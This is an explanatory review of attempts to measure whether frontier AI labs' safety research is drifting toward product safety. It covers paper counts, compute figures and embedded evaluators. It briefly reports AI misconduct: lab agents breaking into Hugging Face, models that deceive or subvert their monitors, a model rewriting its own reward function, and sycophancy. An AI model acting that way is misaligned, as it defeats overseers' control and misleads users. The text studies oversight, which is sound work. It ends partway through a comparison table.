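# External attempts to measure what frontier AI labs' safety researchers work on

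## What drift would mean and what outsiders can see

Frontier AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind appear on nearly every list of them. Longer lists, such as the nine-company list in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), add Meta, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese firms Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Z.ai. Most of these companies say they work on safety, and several outside groups have tried to find out what that work consists of. Some classify the papers the labs publish, as the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, did in 2024. Others grade the companies on scorecards. Much of this effort bears on the suspicion that safety work at the labs is moving away from preventing catastrophes and toward making products better behaved and more useful.

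### Two kinds of safety work

Safety staff do very different jobs. Some test whether a new model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power company's network. Some look for signs that a model deceives the people training it. Some build monitors for AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Others work on privacy, on how a chatbot should answer a user in distress, or on stopping it from insulting people or inventing legal citations.

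Drift is the hypothesis that labs' safety work is moving from catastrophic-risk research toward product safety and commercial usefulness. Catastrophic-risk research is technical work meant to prevent large-scale harm from misuse of AI or from AI acting against its developers' intentions. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, the IAPS study, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) defined "safe AI development" in almost the same way, as building systems "unlikely to pose large-scale misuse or accident risks". Product safety is work that makes a current AI product reliable, inoffensive and lawful for its users.

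These definitions turn on what the work is for, and an outsider usually sees only the work. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best-known case where the two come apart. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted a way to give a machine goals that nobody knows how to write down as a formula, since a badly written formula can reward behavior that nobody wanted. In their method a person watches two short clips of, say, a simulated robot, and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices. It gives each clip a score r, and the scores have to fit the rule that

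probability of preferring A to B = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))),

so that equal scores mean even odds and a large gap makes the choice nearly certain. The robot then learns by trial and error to earn high scores, while people keep judging new clips. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

In 2022 OpenAI applied the same method to language models. Hired raters ranked a model's answers, and OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings, then trained the language model further to produce answers that scored well. The raters preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it trained by a similar method, that November.

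Training on human feedback, a technique from safety research, became a large part of what made chatbots useful. Delaney and colleagues note that it also protects a company's reputation by keeping chatbots from offending users, and they concede that there is no clear boundary between safety research and research that makes models more capable. Yet work on human feedback still includes some of the most forward-looking research on catastrophic risk, such as attempts to supervise systems whose output people can't easily check. A new paper on better human feedback might address those risks or mainly improve a product, and its title may not show which.

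### Why people suspect drift

Critics cite the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team more often than any other event. OpenAI set up the team in July 2023, under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI said it was integrating the team's work into its wider research, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the company had a lot more to do.

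A later complaint came from Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, the lab with the strongest reputation for caution. He resigned in February 2026 with an open letter, writing that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, and that people at the company constantly faced pressure to set aside what matters most. Anthropic told CNN that it was grateful for his work and noted that he had not been its head of safety.

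Both men had inside knowledge that few critics have, but people who resign in protest are not a random sample of safety staff. Sharma's letter also discussed pressure in general, not which projects got people or money. OpenAI's reply illustrates a practical difficulty. When a company spreads a team's members across other groups, outsiders can see that the team name is gone but not whether its research has continued.

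### Three meanings of drift

People who argue about drift often mean different things by it. Some mean that a lab produces less catastrophic-risk research than it used to. Others mean that this research makes up a smaller share of the lab's safety work than before. Still others mean that the content of a team's work has changed, even though its name and broad topic have not. For example, a team might still publish about human feedback, but its papers are now about a chatbot's tone instead of how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

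The number of people at a lab who work on catastrophic risk can rise while their share of the safety staff falls. Suppose a lab has 50 safety staff, with 40 doing catastrophic-risk research and 10 doing product safety. Three years later it has 150, with 60 on catastrophic risk and 90 on product safety. The number working on catastrophic risk has risen by half, but their share has fallen from 80% to 40%. A company spokesman and a critic could each quote a true figure and draw opposite conclusions. If 30 of the 60 have kept their old job titles but now spend their days tuning a chatbot, only 30 people do catastrophic-risk research. That is fewer than at the start, but a headcount by team would not show the decline.

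Whether volume or share matters more depends on the concern. For someone worried about whether anyone will find a reliable way to detect a deceptive model, volume matters most, because a working method is just as useful however many other employees handle privacy complaints. Share is more relevant to what the company will do when safety and revenue conflict, but it is only a rough sign of priorities. A lab whose product gains a hundred million users needs many more people to deal with abuse and privacy, and hiring them lowers the share spent on catastrophic risk even if nobody is moved off that work. Rising volume doesn't prove that a lab is doing enough either, since the danger from its models may be growing faster than its research team.

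### What is public and what is not

Outsiders can read the labs' papers and blog posts, the technical documents released with new models, and their safety frameworks, which are published policies on which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. They can also send the labs questionnaires. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI answered a question about outside testing by naming the American and British AI safety institutes and three independent groups, which had received early versions of its o3 model. Readers can learn from this answer who tested the model, but not how many OpenAI employees worked on the same risks or whether that number was rising or falling.

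Companies don't normally disclose that second sort of information, which covers how staff divide their time, how much computing power each team gets, and what research is never published. Delaney and colleagues give several reasons for not publishing. A company may want to keep a result from competitors if it makes models more capable as well as safer, and details of a defense can help an attacker get around it. Sometimes researchers just don't want to write a paper. These reasons don't apply equally to every subject. Mechanistic interpretability, which means working out from a model's internal numbers what it represents and how it reaches its outputs, is relatively harmless to publish, whereas some work on resisting attacks is safer kept secret. The mix of subjects in published research can therefore differ from the mix of work inside the company, even if nobody intends to mislead.

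Computing power is a recent, partial exception. On September 17, 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes figures on how it allocates computing power. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) that safety work took about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20.

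Anthropic's estimate isn't directly comparable to the 20% that OpenAI once promised, because it is a fraction of one week's research use, while OpenAI's pledge was a fraction of all the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. A single week also can't show a trend. A total for "safety" doesn't separate catastrophic-risk research from product safety, so it can't show drift between them. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of effort, because some safety research needs large training runs and some needs little more than a few people thinking.

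### Evaluators inside the labs

In 2026 a few outsiders gained more access to the labs. In February and March, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, access to their most capable internal models for a pilot study, which METR described in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Also in March, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, call this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators get access to internal systems, staff and documents much as an employee would. A six-day investigation at OpenAI followed in the summer, after the company's agents had broken into the AI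 platform Hugging Face. In September the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to host embedded evaluators.

Anthropic described its arrangement on October 15 in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees work in its offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR publishes its own risk assessments, and Anthropic can require redactions but cannot veto them. Anthropic said it gives evaluators deep access partly because it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. It gave "compute or training information" as an example of commercially sensitive material.

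This arrangement partly covers how computing power is allocated, at least on paper. Anthropic wrote in its September piece that embedded third parties would "monitor key metrics such as the ones in this piece", which include the allocation of computing power. It made no matching promise about how safety staff divide their time.

METR's first large report from inside Anthropic, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR staff held about fifteen interviews and went through internal data on training compute and headcount, according to a summary on the news site Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). A study of drift would need records like these, but METR used them to estimate the pace of progress in capabilities, not to sort safety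 work by purpose. Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about risk, saying it could speed up other AI developers. Anthropic might well object for the same reason to publishing detailed figures on who works on what, and with how many chips.

OpenAI's program is narrower. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, the company named four assessors, each with its own task: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

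- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months asking whether models try to subvert the controls on them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four areas of inquiry, from the incentives that training creates to whether a model's reasoning would give it away.
- METR will look for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, and plans a separate test of the company's monitoring.
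- Goodfire will analyze the internals of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers.
- Transluce will review OpenAI's internal alignment tests for six weeks from early December.

None of these tasks includes the allocation of safety staff or computing power.

The terms would also make it hard to pick up such information incidentally. Apollo's team may talk freely only with pre-approved employees, and no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages, as critics told NPR for *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) also bar Apollo from publishing what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that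 its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

The evaluators chose sensibly, because a model that undermines its own monitoring is a more urgent problem than how a department is staffed. Even in the fuller program that Charnock and colleagues recommend, the minimum list covers only agent monitoring, security controls on agents, and model alignment. A lab could let outsiders inspect all three every quarter without their learning how many of its safety researchers work on catastrophic risk.

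## The 2024 IAPS study of published safety papers

Labs rarely disclose how their safety staff spend their time, but those staff publish papers. In 2024, Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams of IAPS collected the safety papers of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and sorted them by subject. They wanted to help governments and philanthropists decide what to fund, since funders who don't know what the companies are working on may duplicate it. Their numbers are only loosely suited to measuring drift in what safety staff work on, which was not the study's aim.

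### How they chose and sorted the papers

Delaney and colleagues read existing research agendas and surveys of the field, consulted experts, and settled on eleven categories. They chose the three companies as arguably the leading developers of advanced AI, but acknowledged a case for including Meta, Microsoft and other parts of Google.

IAPS looked for papers from January 2022 to July 2024 on the companies' own websites, which its researchers searched by hand, and on arXiv, the server where machine learning researchers post their papers. On arXiv, a program picked out papers that had certain safety-related terms in the title and a first author who listed one of the three companies as an affiliation. A university's paper with a DeepMind researcher as second author therefore counted only if it was on DeepMind's website. The researchers then read titles and abstracts, and the rest of the paper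 when in doubt, to decide which papers were relevant to safe AI development.

IAPS put each paper in the one category that fitted it best, even if the paper touched on several. As a check, it also had GPT-4o assign categories, and it changed some of its own labels as a result.

The study defined safety research fairly strictly by purpose. It excluded research on fixing systems already in use, making models harder to steal, and using AI to strengthen society's defenses. It also excluded some work that companies themselves would call safety. Google DeepMind, for instance, has published on unlearning, which means making a model lose particular knowledge. The study included unlearning papers about dangerous knowledge, but not papers about erasing data on private individuals, because those have less to do with large-scale risks. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues,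 2025), which reused part of the data, describes the study as covering only research done before deployment.

The first version of the study had 61 papers. Delaney and colleagues then found that an error in their code had excluded relevant papers, and the corrected version of September 25, 2024 has 80. One sentence in the corrected version still credits Anthropic with "12 out of the 17" interpretability papers, a figure left over from the first version, although the corrected total is 19. Correcting the error lowered interpretability's share of all papers from 28% to 24%, so a difference of a few points between categories, or between this count and another, doesn't mean much.

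### What the papers were about

| Category | Papers | Share | Aim of the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% | Train models on human or AI judgments, including where people can't easily judge the output |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% | Work out from a model's internal numbers what it represents and how it reaches its outputs |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% | Keep a model's behavior acceptable on unusual inputs and under deliberate attack |
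| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% | Test whether a model has dangerous capabilities or a tendency to use them |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% | Measure and reduce any tendency to gather resources or influence |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% | Get models to report accurately what they believe and how they reasoned |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% | Find safer ways of building AI than today's, for example with mathematical proofs of how a system will behave |
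| Unlearning | 2 | 3% | Remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a bioweapon |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% | Build models with a dangerous trait, such as deception, in order to study it |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% | Prevent harm that arises when AI systems interact |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | 0 | 0% | Limit the harm a model can do even if it is misaligned |

Human feedback and interpretability together make up 50 of the 80 papers. The seven smallest categories share 11.

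Researchers at the three companies may have worked on a subject even if the table shows a zero for it. DeepMind, for example, had a team called "Game Theory and Multi-Agent" and had released Melting Pot, a set of simulated situations for testing whether AI agents cooperate. The search missed this work because some of the papers had first authors from elsewhere and a title like "Melting Pot 2.0" contains no safety keyword.

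### What companies gain from each kind of research

A count of papers can't include unpublished work, so Delaney and colleagues also asked what a company stands to gain from each category. They considered three incentives:

- reputation with customers, the public and possible recruits;
- regulation, meaning help in complying with present or future rules;
- usefulness, meaning whether the research also makes the company's products better.

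The study left the values of staff and leaders out of its analysis. All three companies were founded partly out of concern about large-scale AI risks, but the authors couldn't tell which research topics this concern would lead the companies to favor, and they thought profit might matter more as the stakes grew.

Human feedback does well on all three. It protects a company's reputation and makes chatbots less likely to produce hate speech or advice on committing crimes, which regulators may prohibit. It also makes chatbots more helpful, which *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* describes as the largest benefit.

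Model organisms do badly on all three. Customers and journalists rarely ask about them, and headlines about a lab that built a deceptive AI on purpose could alarm people without explaining why. The results could also give legislators a reason to regulate. They could create legal liability too, since a court may be more likely to find a company negligent if its own research had shown that its products might be unsafe. Because a model organism is usually simpler than the company's best model, studying it teaches the company little about improving its product.

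The regulatory part of this argument is weaker than the rest. In 2024, sanyer, a user of the forum LessWrong, pointed out that it assumes the research will turn up bad news. If researchers tried hard to produce a deceptive model and found it difficult, that would be evidence that alignment is easier than people feared, and companies could use it to argue against regulation.

### How much of the research is useful to products

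Delaney and colleagues' data can be used to count papers by commercial usefulness, though they don't do so themselves. They describe three categories as directly useful to products: human feedback, which makes chatbots more helpful; robustness, which lets companies sell AI for higher-stakes work; and honesty, which makes answers more dependable. Together, these categories contain 44 of the 80 papers (31 + 10 + 3), or 55%. Delaney and colleagues call the economic benefits of interpretability indirect but possibly significant, because engineers can more easily improve a system they understand. Adding the 19 interpretability papers brings the total to 63, or 79%.

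Neither figure measures product safety, although someone who suspects drift could quote either one. Research can be useful to a product and still be meant to prevent a catastrophe. A defense that stops people from tricking a model into explaining how to make a bioweapon also stops them from tricking it into embarrassing the company. According to the study, even safety evaluations have some commercial use, because building a test for a dangerous capability can teach a company how to improve capabilities generally. Adding those 9 papers would bring the total to 72, or 90%, which is too large a share for the measure to distinguish much.

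The human feedback category is the main difficulty, because it mixes today's chatbot training with long-term research on supervision. In one line of the long-term work, a weak model supervises a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system smarter than they are. In another, called debate, two copies of an AI argue and a person decides which is right. A third, iterated distillation and amplification, starts with a person and many copies of a trusted AI, who together do a task better than the person could alone. Researchers train a new AI to imitate the group, give people copies of the new AI, and repeat the process.

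The study doesn't split the 31 papers between these two kinds of work. If all 31 were long-term research, only 13 of the 80 papers, or 16%, would be directly useful. The true figure is between 16% and 55%, and a person worried about drift would mainly want to know where in that range it falls. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to favor the methods that produce useful results sooner, which is a reasonable guess from incentives, but they didn't check it by counting papers.

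Another problem is that the inclusion rule excludes most product safety research. A company could have tripled its research on privacy or on chatbots' treatment of distressed users without changing any number in the table. The study describes the mix of subjects within research that IAPS judged relevant to large-scale risks. It has no figure for all safety work, so it can't show how large a share that research makes up.

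### The papers the search missed

Arthur Conmy, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, made the most specific criticism in the comments on *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong post about the study written by Zach Stein-Perlman, who created the scorecard AI Lab Watch. Conmy wrote that the dataset missed about half of his company's interpretability output in the period. He listed three missing papers, and two blog posts that he considered as good as some Anthropic posts in the dataset. He also thought the human feedback category was very broad, including "basically any post-training paper mentioning 'align'-ing anything", and argued that an equally broad view of interpretability would add two more papers.

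Delaney replied that both searches had missed most of these papers because their titles lacked the keywords and DeepMind's website didn't link to them. He agreed that this was a limitation but declined to add the papers, since adding them only where somebody had complained would treat the companies inconsistently. As for blog posts, the dataset included Anthropic's "Circuit Updates" because Anthropic's website called it a paper, and he preferred to let each company decide what counted as a paper.

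Conmy had also found two papers that he thought were mislabeled as interpretability. Delaney had a better answer to this objection, because Conmy had been looking at GPT-4o's provisional labels. The study itself had classified one of the papers under safety by design and the other under human feedback.

Delaney was right not to patch the dataset, but Conmy's point seriously weakens comparisons between companies. A lab that lists everything on its website and calls its blog posts papers will look more productive than one that doesn't. The ranking of subjects is less affected. Adding all five of Conmy's papers would give interpretability 24 papers out of 85, or 28%, still behind human feedback. However, nobody has checked the other categories as closely as Conmy checked his own.

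Stein-Perlman's objection was more basic. He was interested in the study as a step toward measuring the value of each lab's safety publications, and he called counting papers "crude" because it ignores their quality and sometimes misses valuable work that isn't a paper. A method that other labs adopt counts the same as a minor variation on an old experiment. In *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, he wrote that he had planned to have safety researchers score papers for quality, but gave up largely because he expected to struggle to find scorers.

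### Why one total can't show a trend

The study gives one total per category for a 31-month period. OpenAI released ChatGPT eleven months into that period and dissolved its Superalignment team two months before the end. The total of 31 human feedback papers doesn't show whether their subject shifted from supervising very capable systems to making chatbots pleasant, shifted the other way, or stayed the same.

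Splitting the papers by year would be of limited use. Eighty papers over 31 months is about 31 a year, spread over eleven categories. The smaller categories would have one paper in some years and none in others, so a single researcher changing jobs could look like a change in company strategy. Only human feedback and interpretability have enough papers for meaningful yearly figures, and the human feedback papers would first need to be divided between work on current products and work on long-term oversight.

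### Testing the forecasts

Based on their analysis of companies' incentives, Delaney and colleagues expected somewhat more research on honesty, power-seeking and unlearning, and no large decline in the four biggest categories. They didn't expect incentives to grow much stronger for work on model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design, which had few or no papers. They thought these three categories might progress slowly without money or effort from outside the companies.

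The study did not tell funders what to support, because that also depends on how promising a line of research is and who is best placed to do it. Delaney and Guest went further in *AI Companies' Safety Research Leaves Important Gaps*, using the subtitle to call on governments and philanthropists to fill the gaps. The study did recommend outside support for safety evaluations, regardless of how many papers companies publish on them, because a company that writes its own tests may make them too easy to pass.

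Later events have gone against the forecast most clearly in multi-agent safety. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, argue that AI with general, human-like abilities might first appear as a group of agents with complementary skills, none of them general on its own. Safety tests that examine one model at a time could miss such a system. They propose letting agents interact in virtual economies wholly or partly closed off from the real one, with market rules, reputation systems and auditable records.

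Six months later, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced up to $10 million for outside researchers, in partnership with the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the British government's research agency ARIA. The research topics include realistic test environments, the ways networks of agents fail, and methods for monitoring large numbers of agents once people are using them.

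Multi-agent safety is no longer neglected at one of the three companies. Delaney and colleagues had half expected this, writing that the subject would matter more as companies built agents that act on their own. Some of the change may be in labeling, since DeepMind was studying how agents cooperate long before it put "safety" in the titles of its papers. The growth isn't clear evidence for or against drift, because a company that wants to sell agents that negotiate and trade needs them to do so reliably, whether or not it worries about catastrophe.

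The evidence on model organisms is weaker. Delaney and colleagues had noted that Anthropic researchers pioneered the approach and might continue it despite the company's incentives. Anthropic did continue, and in March 2025 it described an experiment in which its researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to discover it, which three did. But this is one project at the lab most likely to do such work, so it is weak evidence about the other two labs.

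Researchers in the wider field are actively using the method. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) uses four kinds of model organism to test whether a training method makes bad behavior better or worse. For one of them, the researchers trained a model only on conversations in which the user gives a correct answer and the model confirms it. They then checked whether it would also confirm wrong answers. *How to train your model organism* (2026) covers how to build more realistic model organisms, because narrow training can leave traces inside a model that make the planted behavior too easy to find. Papers like these show that researchers value the approach, but they don't show that companies fund it.

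Counts are also especially unreliable here. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three major machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026. Of 2,328 safety papers, it assigned 5 to model organisms and 45 to multi-agent safety. But each paper could have only one subject, and researchers often build a model organism to study something else, such as a training method or a way of detecting lies, so the count can miss that work. The IAPS study can miss it too, because it assigns each paper to one best-fit category. In discussing power-seeking, Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment in which a model tried to rewrite its own reward function, and note that it overlaps with model organisms.

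The conference figures give only limited evidence about safety by design. They include 27 papers on agent foundations, one of three approaches that the IAPS study puts in this category. Agent foundations research tries to define ideas such as agency and optimization precisely enough to build safer systems on them. The 27 papers make up about 1% of the safety papers. This low share is consistent with the forecast of neglect but doesn't show what companies do, because the figures combine universities and companies and leave out preprints and blog posts, where much safety research appears. ARIA had already committed £59 million of public money to work in this field, through a program on AI systems with mathematical safety guarantees, before the IAPS study came out.

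## Later paper counts and the opposite complaint

Zach Stein-Perlman gave up on scoring the labs' papers for quality, but his list of them includes a figure for each year, which the IAPS study does not. He maintained the list until July 2025. The Future of Life Institute then extended it to May 31, 2026, and published the yearly totals in the July 2026 edition of its index.

### Papers on extreme risks, year by year

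The list covers work that is "plausibly helpful for averting large-scale risks from misalignment or misuse". That includes mechanistic interpretability, tests for dangerous capabilities, model organisms, unlearning, and scalable oversight (how people can supervise systems more capable than they are). The list excludes capabilities research, model cards (the documents that describe a new model), and papers on hallucinations (falsehoods that a model presents as fact). Code, data and model weights can count too, although labs nearly always release them with a paper.

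| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January–May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 |
| All three | 22 | 34 | 38 | 20 |
| OpenAI and Google DeepMind only | 15 | 23 | 18 | 12 |

Meta has nine papers over the whole period and Alibaba four. The other four companies in the index have none.

The combined totals for the three companies are evidence against drift, if drift means that labs produce less catastrophic-risk research than they used to. The totals rose in 2024 and 2025, and the 20 papers from five months of early 2026 amount to a pace of 48 a year. But Anthropic accounts for all of the increase in 2025. The other two companies together published five fewer papers in 2025 than in 2024, and Google DeepMind's count fell in both years. The combined pace of those two companies recovered to about 29 papers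 a year in early 2026.

Differences this small could easily come from the way the list was made. In *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024*, Stein-Perlman called his selection "somewhat inconsistent" and wrote that he mostly ignored collaborations with outside researchers, which he thought was "pretty bad". The Future of Life Institute may also use different criteria. Its staff chose all of the 2026 papers and those from the last months of 2025, so the apparent recovery at OpenAI and Google DeepMind coincides with the change of compiler. Only 2023 and 2024 are full years compiled by one person, and OpenAI's jump from 2 papers to 12 makes up most of the rise between them. That jump came in the year OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team, but papers often appear months after the work is done, so a count can stay high for a while after a team is dissolved.

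The companies were also growing fast. Stein-Perlman thought a smaller lab should get more credit for the same output, but found size too hard to measure. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), an article in Fortune, has since reported estimates from Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff through public information. Zeki estimates that research and engineering staff have grown since 2022 by about 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at Google DeepMind. If Anthropic and Google DeepMind grew at those average rates between 2023 and 2025, Anthropic's technical staff became more than six times as large while its papers on the list not quite tripled, and Google DeepMind's staff grew by about 60% while its papers fell by about 30%. Both companies would then have published less than half as much of this research, relative to their size, as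 two years earlier. This drop matters more to someone who wants to know what a company cares about than to someone who just wants the research to exist.

Like the IAPS count, the list leaves out most product safety research, so it can't show whether catastrophic-risk research makes up a smaller share of the labs' safety work.

Lennart Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) tried to measure a different share, the proportion of everything the labs publish that is about safety. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's website. He had a language model judge from each title whether the piece was about safety, capabilities or something else, and fitted a curve over time for each company. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic.

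Anthropic's share can fall while its number of papers on extreme risks rises. Finke suggested that the people behind products such as Claude Code might be publishing more. A commenter on the LessWrong version of his post pointed out that his program hadn't read Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company puts much of its safety work. The missing posts included one about an exercise in which Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models. Finke agreed that he would have to make a second version. Another commenter noted that labs rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable, so safety's share of published work shows little about its share of effort. That objection is hard to answer with any public data, and Finke's "safety" category would still mix catastrophic-risk research with product safety.

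### The complaint that labs neglect real-world harm

Strauss and colleagues, whose study came out in 2025, want more deployment-stage research, the study of how AI systems behave and what harm they do once people are using them. They think the labs pay too little attention to how their products affect people, whereas those who worry about drift think the labs pay too much attention to the products themselves.

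They started with 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by researchers at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. Most of the papers came from OpenAlex, an open database of research. They used a keyword search and then a language model to narrow these to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability. The model also assigned each paper to one of eight categories based on its title and abstract.

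Strauss and colleagues also split the credit for each paper. If a paper has four authors and two of them work at OpenAI, OpenAI gets credit for half a paper and half of the paper's citations. This is fairer to collaborations than the first-author rule that IAPS used for arXiv papers. But a lab gets less credit when it brings in outside partners, even if its own staff did just as much work.

Companies' safety research was concentrated in two categories, alignment and testing, which Strauss and colleagues treat mainly as work done before release. Universities had come to do almost all the research on ethics and bias. Only four papers in the database dealt with moderation and filtering, which are among the most common safeguards in products. None of the papers on how models influence people's behavior covered addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots.

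Their best-known figure is that 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers deal with high-risk uses and harms, including medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and hallucinations. These are percentages of all papers on generative AI, so they don't mean that only 4% of the companies' safety research is about deployment. The papers were also found by keyword, and a paper could be counted just for having the word "financial" in its abstract. Only 18% of the finance papers were about safety or reliability. The figure is a rough sign that these topics get little attention from anyone, but a poor measure of how far companies lag behind universities.

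Research done before release is also hard to separate from research done after it. Strauss and colleagues used two language models to recheck the testing papers. The models classified around 15% to 35% as dealing substantially with systems in use and left many unclassified. Citation totals are even less reliable. The dataset has no citations for OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models with human feedback, which had about 13,000, while all of OpenAI's other papers together had fewer than 18,000.

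### Commerce, existential risk or something else

Strauss and colleagues blame commercial incentives, because a company that documents the harm its product does gives evidence to regulators and to people who might sue it. They also blame what they call "x-risk" ideology, the belief that the greatest danger lies in the model itself and in what it might one day do on its own. They say this belief makes speculative future disasters seem more urgent than the harm people are suffering now.

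Their own data give the commercial explanation some support. After splitting the credit, they count 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers on generative AI. Papers on accuracy, mostly about hallucinations and coding errors, make up 1.6% of the company papers and 0.8% of the university papers. Papers on misinformation make up 0.5% of the company papers and 1.5% of the university papers. A company can sell a more accurate model at a higher price, but it gains much less from studying how people use its model to mislead others. The numbers are small, though, with 24 company papers on accuracy and 8 on misinformation.

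The evidence for the second cause is weaker. Strauss and colleagues point out that alignment and evaluation research both grew out of worries about existential risk. But companies can have other reasons for using a technique today, as they do with human feedback. The study's alignment category covers making a model "functional, helpful, and harmless" as well as research on deception and power-seeking, so the category's growth could come from either kind of work.

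If fear of catastrophe were guiding the labs' research, we would also expect many papers on subjects that matter for catastrophe but earn no money. The IAPS study, which covers about half of the same period, found one paper on model organisms and none on controlling untrusted AIs. Interpretability fits the theory better, since it had 19 papers and its commercial benefits are mostly indirect. Concern about existential risk probably explains some of what the labs study, but not why they publish so little about misinformation, which they could easily afford to study as well.

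The universities are a problem for both explanations because they have no chatbot to protect, yet only 6% of their papers address the high-risk topics. Strauss and colleagues reply that concern about existential risk spread to universities too, through research centers at Berkeley and Stanford. But if a difference between companies and universities counts as evidence for the commercial explanation, and a similarity counts as evidence for the ideological one, it's hard to think of a result that would count against the theory.

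A broader count suggests that the pattern isn't specific to companies. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Between 2020 and 2025, safety's share of the papers rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, overtaking ethics. About 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, and only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers. Part of that gap comes from the definitions, because Silva and Oduro assigned discrimination and privacy to ethics and catastrophic risk to safety before counting. The reliance on automated measurements is more informative. A researcher can run a benchmark on a model in an afternoon, whereas a study of how a chatbot affects lonely teenagers takes months and needs conversation records that only the company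 has.

Lack of access to data is probably the best explanation for the universities' low figure, and Strauss and colleagues discuss it at length, though as a separate problem. It doesn't explain the companies' low figure, because they have the records. For them, the commercial explanation remains the most plausible.

These findings are compatible with the drift hypothesis. A paper on making a chatbot more helpful before its release is product safety research, which someone worried about drift would count as a sign of it. Strauss and colleagues would count the same paper as pre-deployment research, and so as a sign that the company neglects what happens after deployment. Labs could be neglecting both catastrophic risks and the harm their products do while working hard to make those products pleasant to use.

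### One paper under three inclusion rules

In 2023 Mrinank Sharma, who later resigned from Anthropic with an open letter, led a study there called *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. It found that models trained on human feedback tend to be sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear, probably because the people who rate answers sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. The reward models trained on those ratings sometimes score such answers higher too.

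The paper could count as product safety, because a chatbot that praises bad ideas is a bad product and can harm people who rely on it. It could equally count as catastrophic-risk research. If raters reward agreement over truth on simple questions, they may do the same when a much more capable system gives them an answer they can't check. Here is where the paper would fall under each study's written rules.

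| Scheme | Where the paper fits | How it would affect the results |
|---|---|---|
| Delaney and colleagues | Enhancing human feedback, or possibly honest AI | One more paper in a category that is already large, or in one that had only three |
| Strauss and colleagues | Deployment-stage risks, whose definition names sycophancy | More attention to real-world harm |
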